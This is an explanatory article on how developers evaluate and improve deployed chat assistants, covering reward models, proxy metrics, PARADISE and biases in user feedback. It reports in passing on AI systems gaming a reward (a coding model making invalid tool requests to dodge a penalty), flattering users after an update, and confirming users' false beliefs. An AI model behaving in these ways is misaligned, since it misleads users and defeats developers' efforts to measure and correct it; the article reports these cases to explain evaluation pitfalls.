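# Feedback loops in the development of conversational AI: evaluating, changing and re-testing deployed assistants

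## What a feedback loop is in a conversational system

A conversational system, or assistant, is software that people use by talking or writing to it in turns. ChatGPT is the best-known example; others book travel, answer employees' questions about company rules or write code. The system includes the language model that produces the replies, the instructions and tools around the model, and the interface. A feedback loop is the cycle in which developers observe such a system in use, change it, test the change and release it. They need this cycle because nobody can foresee everything people will say to the system, and a language model's behaviour is hard to predict from its design.

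The cycle has six steps. A team chooses a goal, collects signals of how well the system meets it, diagnoses the failures, makes a change, tests the change, and releases it while watching the results. In practice teams move back and forth between steps (a diagnosis may reveal that the goal was wrong), but the order is useful for following a single fault from discovery to repair.

### One fault through six steps

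Suppose a traveller in Leeds asks an assistant for a flight on "5/6", meaning 5 June, and the assistant books 6 May.

*Choosing a goal* determines what counts as a failure. The team wants each booking to have the date that the traveller meant. "Fewer complaints" would be a poor goal, since some travellers will notice a wrong date only at the airport. The team cannot observe what people mean, so it needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. It uses the share of bookings that travellers leave unchanged for a day.

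*Collecting signals* yields two kinds of evidence. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgement developers infer from behaviour or wording, such as a cancellation two minutes after the booking or the message "no, June".

*Diagnosis* means reading the conversations behind those signals. The fault looks erratic at first because only 132 of the 365 dates in a year are ambiguous when written as numbers. "25/6", for example, never goes wrong because there is no 25th month. Most of the affected travellers live outside the United States. The logs show that the booking software received 6 May and booked 6 May, so the mistake happened earlier, when the model interpreted the message.

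For *the change*, the team could instruct the model to repeat the date in words before booking, give it the traveller's country, add a calendar to the interface, or retrain the model on corrected examples. It tries the instruction, which takes almost no effort. In *testing*, the team replays stored conversations on the new version, including those the old version handled well. The model now prompts the traveller for confirmation even when they wrote "5 June", so the team limits the instruction to dates in figures.

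*Release* starts with a small share of travellers, often as an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. Cancellations fall, but slightly fewer people finish their bookings, perhaps because of the extra question. The drop in completed bookings becomes the next problem for the team to work on.

Real diagnoses are less clear-cut. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes a loop like this at the chip maker NVIDIA, for an employee assistant with 800 active users a week. The team gathered 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were thumbs-down, and looked for the causes of the negative ones. In 26 cases the system had sent the question to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for holidays instead of the one for policies. The team attributed roughly 16 more to errors in a step that rewrites questions,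 such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation. Both faults were specific enough to fix by retraining small models. The team classed the remaining 453 negative ratings, 91.5% of the 495, as "other".

### How developers build and adjust an assistant

Where a team can intervene depends on how the assistant works. The assistant is built on a base model, a neural network that developers have trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Training sets the network's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A base model continues text and does little else. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling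 law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, generates a two-sentence answer and stops.

Post-training makes this difference. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the next-word training on well-written examples of questions and answers. The model learns the form of a conversation, in which a reply follows a question and then ends. Each example shows the model one text to imitate.

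For many questions, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Developers therefore collect preference data, in which a person or another model compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. As Lambert points out, the preferred reply only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

A reward model turns these comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model itself, retrained so that it reads a prompt and a reply and gives a single number. The standard recipe borrows a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *d* is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, then

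P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit people's choices. It can then score replies that no person has seen.

Reinforcement learning uses the score to train the assistant's model. The model generates several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The process repeats with new prompts. The score only approximates what people want, so optimising too much for it makes the replies worse. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check and reward answers that pass.

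Other adjustments don't change the weights. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, with instructions on tone, limits and available tools. In retrieval, software searches documents and adds the results to the model's input, so that the model does not have to rely on information stored in its weights. A tool is an outside program, such as the flight-booking software above. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the program runs it, and the result is added to the text that the model continues.

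Editing the system prompt takes minutes, while training a new base model is the most expensive change. Post-training lies between the two and can improve a model a lot. Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid only the post-training. He calls post-training the quickest place to add a feature to a model.

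### Design loops and training loops

The travel team ran a design loop, in which people read the evidence and decide what to change. It could instead have run a training loop, in which the evidence itself becomes training data or reward. Each booking not cancelled within a day would count as a success and each one cancelled sooner as a failure, and reinforcement learning would adjust the model's weights without anyone having to identify dates as the problem.

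The training loop is fast because no person has to read the transcripts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The software records how real users react to Composer, Cursor's coding model. The system condenses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards, recalculates the model's weights, tests the new version and, if the results hold up, deploys it. One round takes about five hours, and a team that reads transcripts and debates remedies will rarely finish one that quickly.

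A training loop has no reader, so it also leaves no explanation of its changes. In a design loop, somebody can point to the altered sentence and say why it is there. A training loop slightly changes a large number of weights, and the reason for any new behaviour has to be traced through the rewards. For example, the developers of Composer originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Because these examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers used a design loop to repair the training loop, by noticing the pattern, working out its cause and counting invalid requests as failures.

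A faulty change in a design loop can also be hard to find, because being able to read the change helps only once somebody suspects it. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added an instruction to its coding assistant's system prompt to make replies less wordy. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction lowered the quality of code from three models, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Other faulty changes had reached different groups of users on different dates, and the combined effect looked like a general decline. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

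### A calendar and a telephone line

Both kinds of loop are older than language models. In *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications*, Kelley (1984) built a design loop around CAL, a program that let office workers keep an appointment calendar in ordinary English. Kelley started from what people typed, whereas designers of such programs had usually started from a theory of grammar.

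Kelley interviewed 23 professionals about their calendars and wrote the database functions. He then let people use a program that could not yet understand language, while he read their messages in another room and supplied the answers himself. He called this the OZ paradigm, and researchers still use the method, which they call a "Wizard of Oz" experiment. From the messages he built the first version of a language processor, which 15 more people tried while he stepped in wherever it failed. After each session he extended the dictionaries and the program to handle what that person had typed. He also reran difficult messages from earlier sessions to check that new entries had not broken old ones, as the travel team did with its stored conversations.

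Each new participant might phrase things differently, so it was unclear whether the dictionary would ever stop growing. The first participant added 55 words and the second 22, and after ten sessions growth had nearly stopped. Kelley then withdrew from the exchange and tested the program on six new people, who entered 87 appointments. CAL stored three of them wrongly and nobody corrected them, a success rate of 97%. The rate drops to 86% if errors that the user or the program caught, and cases that CAL settled by asking a question, also count as failures. All three uncorrected errors came from one person who wrote times like "630", without a colon. Another message failed because it contained "July 15 to 29", a form that no earlier participant had used. Kelley blamed such failures on the designer, not the user. His test was small, at about an hour per person, and the vocabulary probably stopped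 growing so soon because calendars are a narrow subject.

NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey, is an early example of the training loop. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) wanted to replace the usual practice of building a few versions by hand and comparing them. NJFun repeatedly had to choose whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to confirm the output of its unreliable speech recogniser. The researchers described a conversation by seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and the number of attempts so far. This gave 42 situations with two sensible actions each, and so 2^42 (over four trillion) possible policies.

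To gather evidence, they had NJFun choose at random between the two actions in 311 calls. A call earned +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time of day, and −1 otherwise. From the records they estimated how often each action in each situation led to each next situation, and from that the value of every action:

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

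The value Q of taking action *a* in situation *s* is the immediate reward R plus the value of the best action *a′* in each situation *s′* that may follow, weighted by the probability P of reaching *s′*. Solving this for all situations at once yields the best policy without testing each of the four trillion policies. Under the resulting policy, the system began with an open question, became more directive if that failed, and mostly asked for confirmation when the recogniser's confidence was low.

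In 124 calls with new participants, the learned policy's completion rate was 64%, compared with 52% for random choices (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Completion rose from 46% to 69% on each caller's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, when people were new to the system, though that drop could be due to chance. Callers' own ratings did not improve. The participants were AT&T employees working through six set tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would work for the public. Random choice is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with five standard hand-made ones, using the few training calls that happened to fit each. It outperformed all five, but its lead over the best of them was not statistically significant.

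### What language models changed

NJFun could score a call because each task had one right answer. Most requests to a modern assistant don't. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used another model to classify real questions that users had put to GPT-4. It classed 26,070 of them, about three quarters, as open-ended, with several valid responses, and 8,817 as closed. The sample held only short, single messages in English, so the share in all traffic may differ. Lambert illustrates the difficulty with two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different assistants. Both do what he asked, and no database can establish which is better. Developers have to rely on people's preferences, or on a model's prediction of them.

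A single change can now also affect more of a system's behaviour. When Kelley added a date format to CAL's dictionary, he changed how CAL handled that format. In NJFun, a researcher could look up the learned choice for each of the 42 situations in a table. A language model produces every reply from the same weights, so an update aimed at one behaviour can affect any other. For example, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

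OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward meant to encourage its playful style happened to favour replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The developers applied the reward only when training with the Nerdy instructions, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in replies without them. Staff first measured the habit after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, and thought it unimportant. They traced the cause only after GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant's prompt to stop it mentioning goblins.

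## Deciding what counts as better

The travel team's new version led to fewer cancellations but also slightly fewer completed bookings. Whether it is better depends on how much each result matters, which the team has to decide for itself.

Most assistants exist to help the user do something, such as board the right flight or find out how much holiday is left. Developers seldom see whether this happens, so they choose among proxies. Task success is whether the system met a checkable standard, such as making a booking for the requested date. Satisfaction is how users rate the experience. Engagement is how much they use the system, measured in messages or minutes, and retention is whether they come back after a week or a month. Cost includes the company's spending on computing and staff, as well as the user's time.

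All of these measures can improve while users get less help. A traveller may give five stars before noticing that the booking has the wrong date. A long conversation with a booking assistant usually means the user is having trouble, whereas people who talk to a chatbot for fun may want a long one. Meta, for example, used engagement to guide the development of its social chatbots.

### PARADISE: letting users set the weights

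In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two telephone systems for train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail with a yes or no. The other included what it had recognized in its next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and left the caller to object if it was wrong. The first system completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell whether the higher completion rate mattered more than the extra length.

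Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed a way to settle such questions. They first define the task as a list of items that the caller and the system must convey to each other. For the trains, these are the departure city, the arrival city, morning or evening, and the time of the train. Test callers receive a scenario with known right answers, and the researchers count how many items come out right. They then correct for lucky guesses with a statistic called kappa:

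κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of items the system got right, and P(E) is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that every item was right, and a κ of 0 means the system did no better than guessing. In Walker and colleagues' invented example, the careful system gets 318 of 400 items right and the quick one gets 236. With P(E) at 0.079, κ is 0.777 for the careful system and 0.555 for the quick one.

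The next step is to measure costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The overall score is

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* · N(*cᵢ*)

where each *cᵢ* is a cost, and α and the *wᵢ* are weights. N standardises a measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. This puts seconds, utterances and κ on one scale.

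The weights come from the users. After the call, each person fills in a satisfaction survey, and a multiple linear regression finds the weights with which success and costs best predict the answers. For 16 invented callers, the result is

Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Repairs count for almost twice as much as success, so the quick system scores 0.44 and the other −0.44, even though the quick one gets more items wrong. With so few callers, the difference is just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07). The equation leaves out the total number of utterances because it correlates almost perfectly with the number of repairs.

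Suppose the travel team runs this regression and finds a weight of 0.5 for success and 0.3 for the number of turns. The version that repeats the date raises success by 0.4 standard deviations but adds 1.0 standard deviation in turns. The change in the score is

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.1

By this formula, the team should keep the old version. If the weight on turns were 0.2, the two versions would tie, and at 0.1 the new one would win by 0.1. The decision therefore depends on this weight, which the team estimated from a survey.

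### Where the regression breaks

A linear formula gives every extra turn the same penalty, though users may not mind going from three turns to five but lose patience between twenty and twenty-two. The formula also scores success and length separately, though people may forgive a long conversation if it ends with the right ticket. And a regression shows which measures correlate with satisfaction, not whether changing one of them would change satisfaction.

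Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), note that the weights become unreliable when two predictors are closely correlated, because small variations in the data then change the weights a lot. They set the limit at a correlation of 0.7. They also discuss an earlier criticism of the survey, that adding up its eight answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. The questions cover matters as different as the clarity of the voice and whether the person would use the system regularly.

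Hajdinjak and Mihelič applied the method to a weather service in two "Wizard of Oz" experiments with 76 and 68 people. In the first, a person both interpreted what callers said and steered the conversation. In the second, new software steered the conversation. The equation from the first experiment explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction, and its strongest predictor was how often the service replied that it had no data. The equation from the second explained 26%, and its predictors were checking questions, κ and elapsed time. The two equations had no predictor in common. Both percentages exclude about a tenth of the observations, which the researchers removed as outliers. With those included, the figures were 44% and 18%.

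This complicates a feedback loop, in which the system changes every round. Walker and colleagues suggested that a team could stop collecting ratings once it had the weights, but warned against using them for other systems or tasks. The weather experiments suggest that even a new version of the same service may need a new survey.

The method also relies on a satisfaction survey that callers fill in when they hang up, so it can't account for mistakes they discover later. If many wrong dates go unnoticed, the travel team's weight on success will be too low. Another limitation is that κ needs a list of right answers, which open-ended requests don't have. Walker and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their own example, where κ scores a slow local train as highly as an express. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, reports that developers now use PARADISE much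 less because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it. Teams must still decide how much extra user effort a gain in success is worth, a choice that PARADISE made explicit.

### Measures that come early and measures that come late

Retention may be closer to what a company wants than any score for a single conversation, but it takes weeks or months to observe. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe how Adobe handled this problem for an assistant that answers questions about its data platform for businesses. They call engagement, satisfaction and retention lag measures, because a team can obtain them only after releasing the system. To guide daily work, they needed lead measures, which respond to a change at once and are likely to affect the lag measures later. They chose error rates, which annotators work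 out by reading samples of real conversations.

At first the error rate was a poor guide. An early version made errors in over half of its answers, yet customers were enthusiastic and did not seem to notice that many. The team concluded that people tolerate some errors much better than others, and sorted them by severity:

- **Severity 0:** the answer looks right but is wrong. The user may act on it, and loses trust on finding out.
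- **Severity 1:** the answer looks wrong, and the user has no way to get a better one.
- **Severity 2:** the answer looks wrong, but the user can fix the problem, for example by rephrasing the question.

Sorting errors by severity changed what the team worked on. Many severity-0 errors were confident answers to questions outside the assistant's subject, so the engineers added a classifier to reject such questions. In Adobe's published illustrative figures, these errors fell from 21.6% to 6.2%. However, the classifier also rejected some legitimate questions, which left those users stuck. The engineers could not quickly make it more precise, so they added a control that let users override the rejection. This turned a severity-1 error into a severity-2 error without any change to a model. A plain error rate would have shown no benefit from the override, since the classifier was wrong as often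 as before.

Wrong dates are among the travel assistant's most severe errors because the confirmation looks normal. Asking travellers to check the date helps them catch some of these errors while they are still easy to fix.

A lead measure is useful only if improvements in it are followed by better results later. Maharaj and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a more correct assistant will eventually bring better results for users. They planned A/B tests of the assistant's effect on engagement and productivity but had not yet run them. Once the later figures are in, a team in this position should check whether the versions with fewer severe errors also kept more users.

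### When silence counts as success

Companies have long judged customer service chatbots by deflection or containment, the share of enquiries that never reach a member of staff. This proxy is convenient but can be badly misleading, because it includes people who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people contact a chatbot. It helps 400 of them, 300 ask for a person, and 300 give up. If the company counts every enquiry that didn't reach staff as resolved, its resolution rate is 70%, though the chatbot helped only 40%. If the company then hides the button for reaching staff, and 100 of the people who would have pressed it give up instead, the rate rises to 80% even though 100 more people go without help.

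Vendors of these systems now use stricter definitions, but a customer's silence can still count as success. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent Fin resolves. Under Fin's pricing rules, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "that helped". It is "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer and asks for nothing more within 24 hours. Assumed resolutions explicitly include frustrated customers who just leave, and Intercom bills for these too. However, Intercom does not charge when Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

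Other companies define a resolved conversation differently. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a session can count as "resolved implied" when it times out without the user confirming anything, according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*. Microsoft also defines an abandon rate for sessions that end after an hour of inactivity with neither a resolution nor a handover, and describes it as a "fail-quietly signal". Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets a 72-hour wait and requires an AI model to confirm that the answer was relevant, though a relevant answer may not solve the problem. The same conversation could count as a success for one vendor and not for another, so a buyer can't compare their headline rates.

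It is hard to say how many of the silent customers gave up, but surveys suggest that many did. BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved* summarises a December 2023 Gartner survey of 5,728 customers, in which 73% used self-service at some point but only 14% of issues were fully resolved there. That survey covered self-service of every kind and is now three years old. More recently, Gartner (2026) asked 3,566 customers about chatbots, and only 27% were willing to try one again after a bad experience. A company that counts customers who gave up as successes may therefore be losing them without knowing it.

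Keeping customers in the conversation does not prove that an agent is succeeding either. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated customers with complaints. Customers tended to leave early when the agent was weaker, but an agent could also keep a customer talking for many turns without dealing with the complaint.

A more informative measure is whether the customer has to get in touch again. In the forum post *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) asked Intercom for this measure on behalf of Deliverect, which uses Fin. He wanted to count people who open a new conversation within a set time, and noted that even a customer who confirms a solution may find out later that it doesn't work. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. Another forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different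 channel* (2026), points out that people who telephone or email instead are harder to trace.

Developers can also check whether the system hands over the right conversations to staff. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for an agent that questions customers and routes their cases. Precision is the share of handovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary handovers that took place. Hiding the button for reaching staff would lower recall but raise the containment rate. The drawback is that somebody must first judge which conversations needed a person.

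### Klarna changes its mind, partly

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. He wanted customers always to have the option of a human (interview carried in The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). Klarna had started a pilot scheme for new staff, which had two people at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that the company otherwise kept its policy of not replacing employees who left.

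Siemiatkowski soon clarified that he had not given up on AI. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports him saying that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled person. By November, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Klarna also described satisfaction with the assistant as "on-par" with that for human agents.

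That comparison is weaker than it looks, because if the assistant takes the easy questions and people take the hard ones, the assistant could match people's average while being worse than them at both. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained that answers were generic and that the assistant could not handle complicated questions. A Klarna spokesperson's claim that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch is better evidence, because customers whose problems weren't solved would tend to come back.

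The cost figures need similar care, because total spending can rise even when a company saves money on each user. Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, but its active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth.

### What companies say they optimise for

In August 2025, a little over three months after the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes their return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

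Adobe, by contrast, lists engagement among the ultimate measures of its assistant's success. The two companies differ less than this suggests, because return visits are also a form of use, and OpenAI hopes that satisfied users will subscribe. OpenAI's two measures, whether people return and whether they got what they came for, can also conflict. Someone who asks ChatGPT every evening whether a partner still loves them returns daily without resolving the question. If ChatGPT fully answers a tax question, the user may not need it again until next year. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its statement, saying that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness that go beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It does not explain how it finds out what a person came for.

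Stated goals like these are worth comparing with the metric used to decide whether to release a new version or pay a vendor. Intercom describes an outcome as Fin successfully delivering value, but it also charges for customers who left in frustration.

### Testing the proxy

A team can test a proxy before relying on it. The travel team, for example, counts bookings that travellers leave unchanged for a day. To see how well this count reflects the goal, it could read 200 conversations and compare the date each traveller meant with the date booked. If 20 dates were wrong and travellers had changed only 12 of them within a day, the proxy would miss 40% of the errors.

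The proxy gives a result after a day, but changes in it are harder to attribute to the new version, because people also cancel when their plans change or fares drop. Random assignment spreads those cancellations evenly over both versions. Retention would be a worse choice because so many things affect whether people book with the same company again that the effect of one confirmation question would probably be too small to detect.

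It also helps to look for the easiest way to improve the number without helping anyone. In this case, the company could make bookings difficult to cancel. A person might reject that idea, but a training loop can reinforce any behaviour that improves the number. Cursor's engineers, for example, found that their coding model had learned to make invalid requests to avoid a penalty. To guard against this, the team can also count how many travellers contact staff about a wrong date, since that number would rise if cancelling became harder.

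## Collecting feedback from users and knowing its biases

The travel team needs evidence from travellers to find out whether its assistant books the right dates. Travellers may rate a reply, write a comment, choose between two replies, ask for another reply, edit the text, leave, or object in the conversation. These reactions depend on how good the reply was, but also on the travellers' patience, taste and reasons for using the assistant.

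### Ratings, comments and choices

Few users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and doing so doesn't help them finish their task. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant.

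A thumbs-down shows that a user was dissatisfied, but not why. For the travel assistant, it could mean a wrong date, an expensive flight or a long-winded reply. A thumbs-up means the user was pleased at the time, even if the reply was false or merely flattering. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. The researchers used a model to find those where Claude might have distorted a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, which they often said they regretted. It was above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so the researchers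 could not tell which reply had prompted it.

Written comments can explain what went wrong, but many are as vague as "wrong". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people to find out why. Some knew what they wanted but could not put it into words. Others avoided the effort: "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it." Several less experienced users had not known they could give feedback. In a second study, 20 people tried both ChatGPT and a version with feedback aids, and they gave more and better feedback with the aids. A team that redesigns its feedback form should therefore expect the number of complaints to change even if the assistant's replies stay the same.

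Some assistants occasionally show users two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Because the same person judges both, it matters less whether that person is harsh or generous. However, people normally see one reply and act on it, and Hong and colleagues warn that these votes may not match how people behave in ordinary use.

The people who vote may also differ from ordinary users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that people visit to test models against each other. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversation logs. The LMSYS conversations were shorter and included more strange or ill-defined tasks.

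### Who answers

Even honest ratings mislead if some users are more likely to give them than others. Suppose the travel assistant sends a million replies and 90% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 0.2% of the time, always with a thumbs-up, while dissatisfied users rate 1% of the time, always with a thumbs-down.

- 900,000 × 0.2% = 1,800 thumbs-up
- 100,000 × 1% = 1,000 thumbs-down

Of the 2,800 ratings, 36% are negative, although only 10% of the replies failed. Collecting more ratings would not close this gap, since the ratings from ten million replies would still be 36% negative.

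If *f* is the share of replies that fail, and dissatisfied users are *r* times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, then

negative share of ratings = *rf* / (*rf* + 1 − *f*)

In the example, *r* is 5. A team that sees only the ratings doesn't know *r*, so it cannot work out *f*. If everyone were equally likely to rate, 36% negative ratings would mean that 36% of replies had failed. If *r* were 10, only about 5% would have failed. For the same reason, although about 40% of the ratings for NVIDIA's employee assistant were negative, it did not necessarily fail 40% of the time.

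Trends in user ratings can be just as misleading. Suppose the travel team makes the thumbs-up button more prominent, and satisfied users then leave a rating 0.4% of the time. The team now gets 3,600 thumbs-up and still gets 1,000 thumbs-down, so the negative share falls from 36% to 22% even though the replies haven't changed.

*Who's in Charge?* found that potentially harmful patterns became more common in rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. As models improve, they may make fewer basic mistakes. Fewer people would then leave ratings because of those mistakes, so other problems would make up a larger share of the ratings.

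To estimate *r*, the travel team could ask randomly chosen users whether the last reply helped, and compare their answers with the ratings that people volunteer. Some users will ignore the question, so this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

### What people do instead of rating

Implicit signals are far more common than explicit ones. In the 40,000 sessions that produced 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. They used software to find messages that closely resembled the one before, then had a language model check the matches.

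A repeated request often means that the reply failed, but it can also mean that the user enjoyed a joke and wants another. A click on the regenerate button is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who asks for a third slogan may have disliked the first two or may want a choice. Recording which version the user then copies or discusses helps resolve the ambiguity.

Edits are more specific. If the assistant drafts an email and the user changes it before sending, the developers have both the draft and the text the user wanted. But an edit can reflect taste, or information that the assistant never had. Changing "Dear Ms Patel" to "Hi Anita" doesn't show that the draft was wrong. Many edits also happen in another program, where the developers can't see them. Some people Sharma and colleagues interviewed accepted a mediocre reply and fixed it by hand because that was faster than asking again. This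 looks like success to the developers. For software that completes code as people type, a partial remedy is to measure the share of suggestions that programmers accept. Nam and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't carry over to chat, where users don't necessarily accept anything.

Abandonment is the hardest signal to interpret because the logs record only that a conversation stopped. The interviewees often left a bad conversation to start a new one or ask a competitor's assistant, and one abandoned a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Customer-service companies that count silence as success can mistake such failures for resolved problems.

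The preceding exchange can help explain why a user stopped replying. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints and found that when the assistant responded badly, over 83% of the conversations ended immediately. A user who leaves after a complaint and a poor apology has probably given up, whereas one who leaves after a flight confirmation may have everything they need.

Some researchers infer feedback from how people read. Hong and colleagues treat a reply as skimmed if the user writes again within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. For a 100-character reply, the limit is 15 seconds. They set these limits by studying what users did before pressing "dislike". The rule would also flag a satisfied user who found the answer in the first line.

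In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid participants and tracked their gaze through a webcam. With these data added, a reward model predicted which replies people preferred with 64% accuracy, up from 55%. However, few travellers would let a booking assistant track their gaze.

### Feedback in the conversation

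People also react to a reply in their next message. Liu and colleagues sort these reactions into five types, which might look like this for the traveller in Leeds:

- **Praise:** "Perfect, thanks."
- **Rephrasing:** "I want to fly on the fifth of June."
- **Correction with the answer:** "No, June, not May."
- **Correction without the answer:** "That's the wrong date."
- **Request for clarification:** "Which day is that flight?"

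The most useful feedback for finding a fault is a correction that includes the answer the user wanted, because it shows both the mistake and how to fix it. If the correction leaves out the answer, somebody still has to work out what the user wanted. Other feedback is harder to interpret, since it is easy to confuse a rephrased request with a change of mind, or praise with politeness.

The last type is loosely defined. Liu and colleagues use it for requests for information that the reply left out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses it for expressions of doubt, such as "Are you sure?" Two teams that use the same five names may therefore count different things.

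Users can also complain that a response missed a requirement they never mentioned. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it should be vegan, even though the recipe was a reasonable answer to the request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model which pieces of negative feedback should apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it selected 47.9% of them. The rest might help an assistant adapt to one person but could make it worse for others.

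*Learning through Discernment* (2026) handles ambiguous reactions by asking a model whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result and how good the attempt was. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count as clear verdicts.

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary enormously with what researchers count:

| What counts as feedback | Source | How common |
|---|---|---|
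| Pressing "dislike" | Hong and colleagues | 0.16% of sessions |
| Pressing either thumb | Nam and colleagues | 0.6% of messages |
| Written feedback in ChatGPT conversations | earlier research cited by Sharma and colleagues | just under 4% of conversations |
| Positive or negative wording | Nam and colleagues | about 8% of messages |
| Any of the five types | Liu and colleagues | over half of later user messages |

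Liu and colleagues got their high figure by annotating 109 conversations message by message. They counted even a mild request to add something, such as a label on a chart, as feedback. About two thirds of the conversations came from an earlier set in which other researchers had already marked feedback, so those were bound to contain some. Long conversations are also not typical, because a user who gets a good answer straight away can leave, and many who stay do so because something is still wrong.

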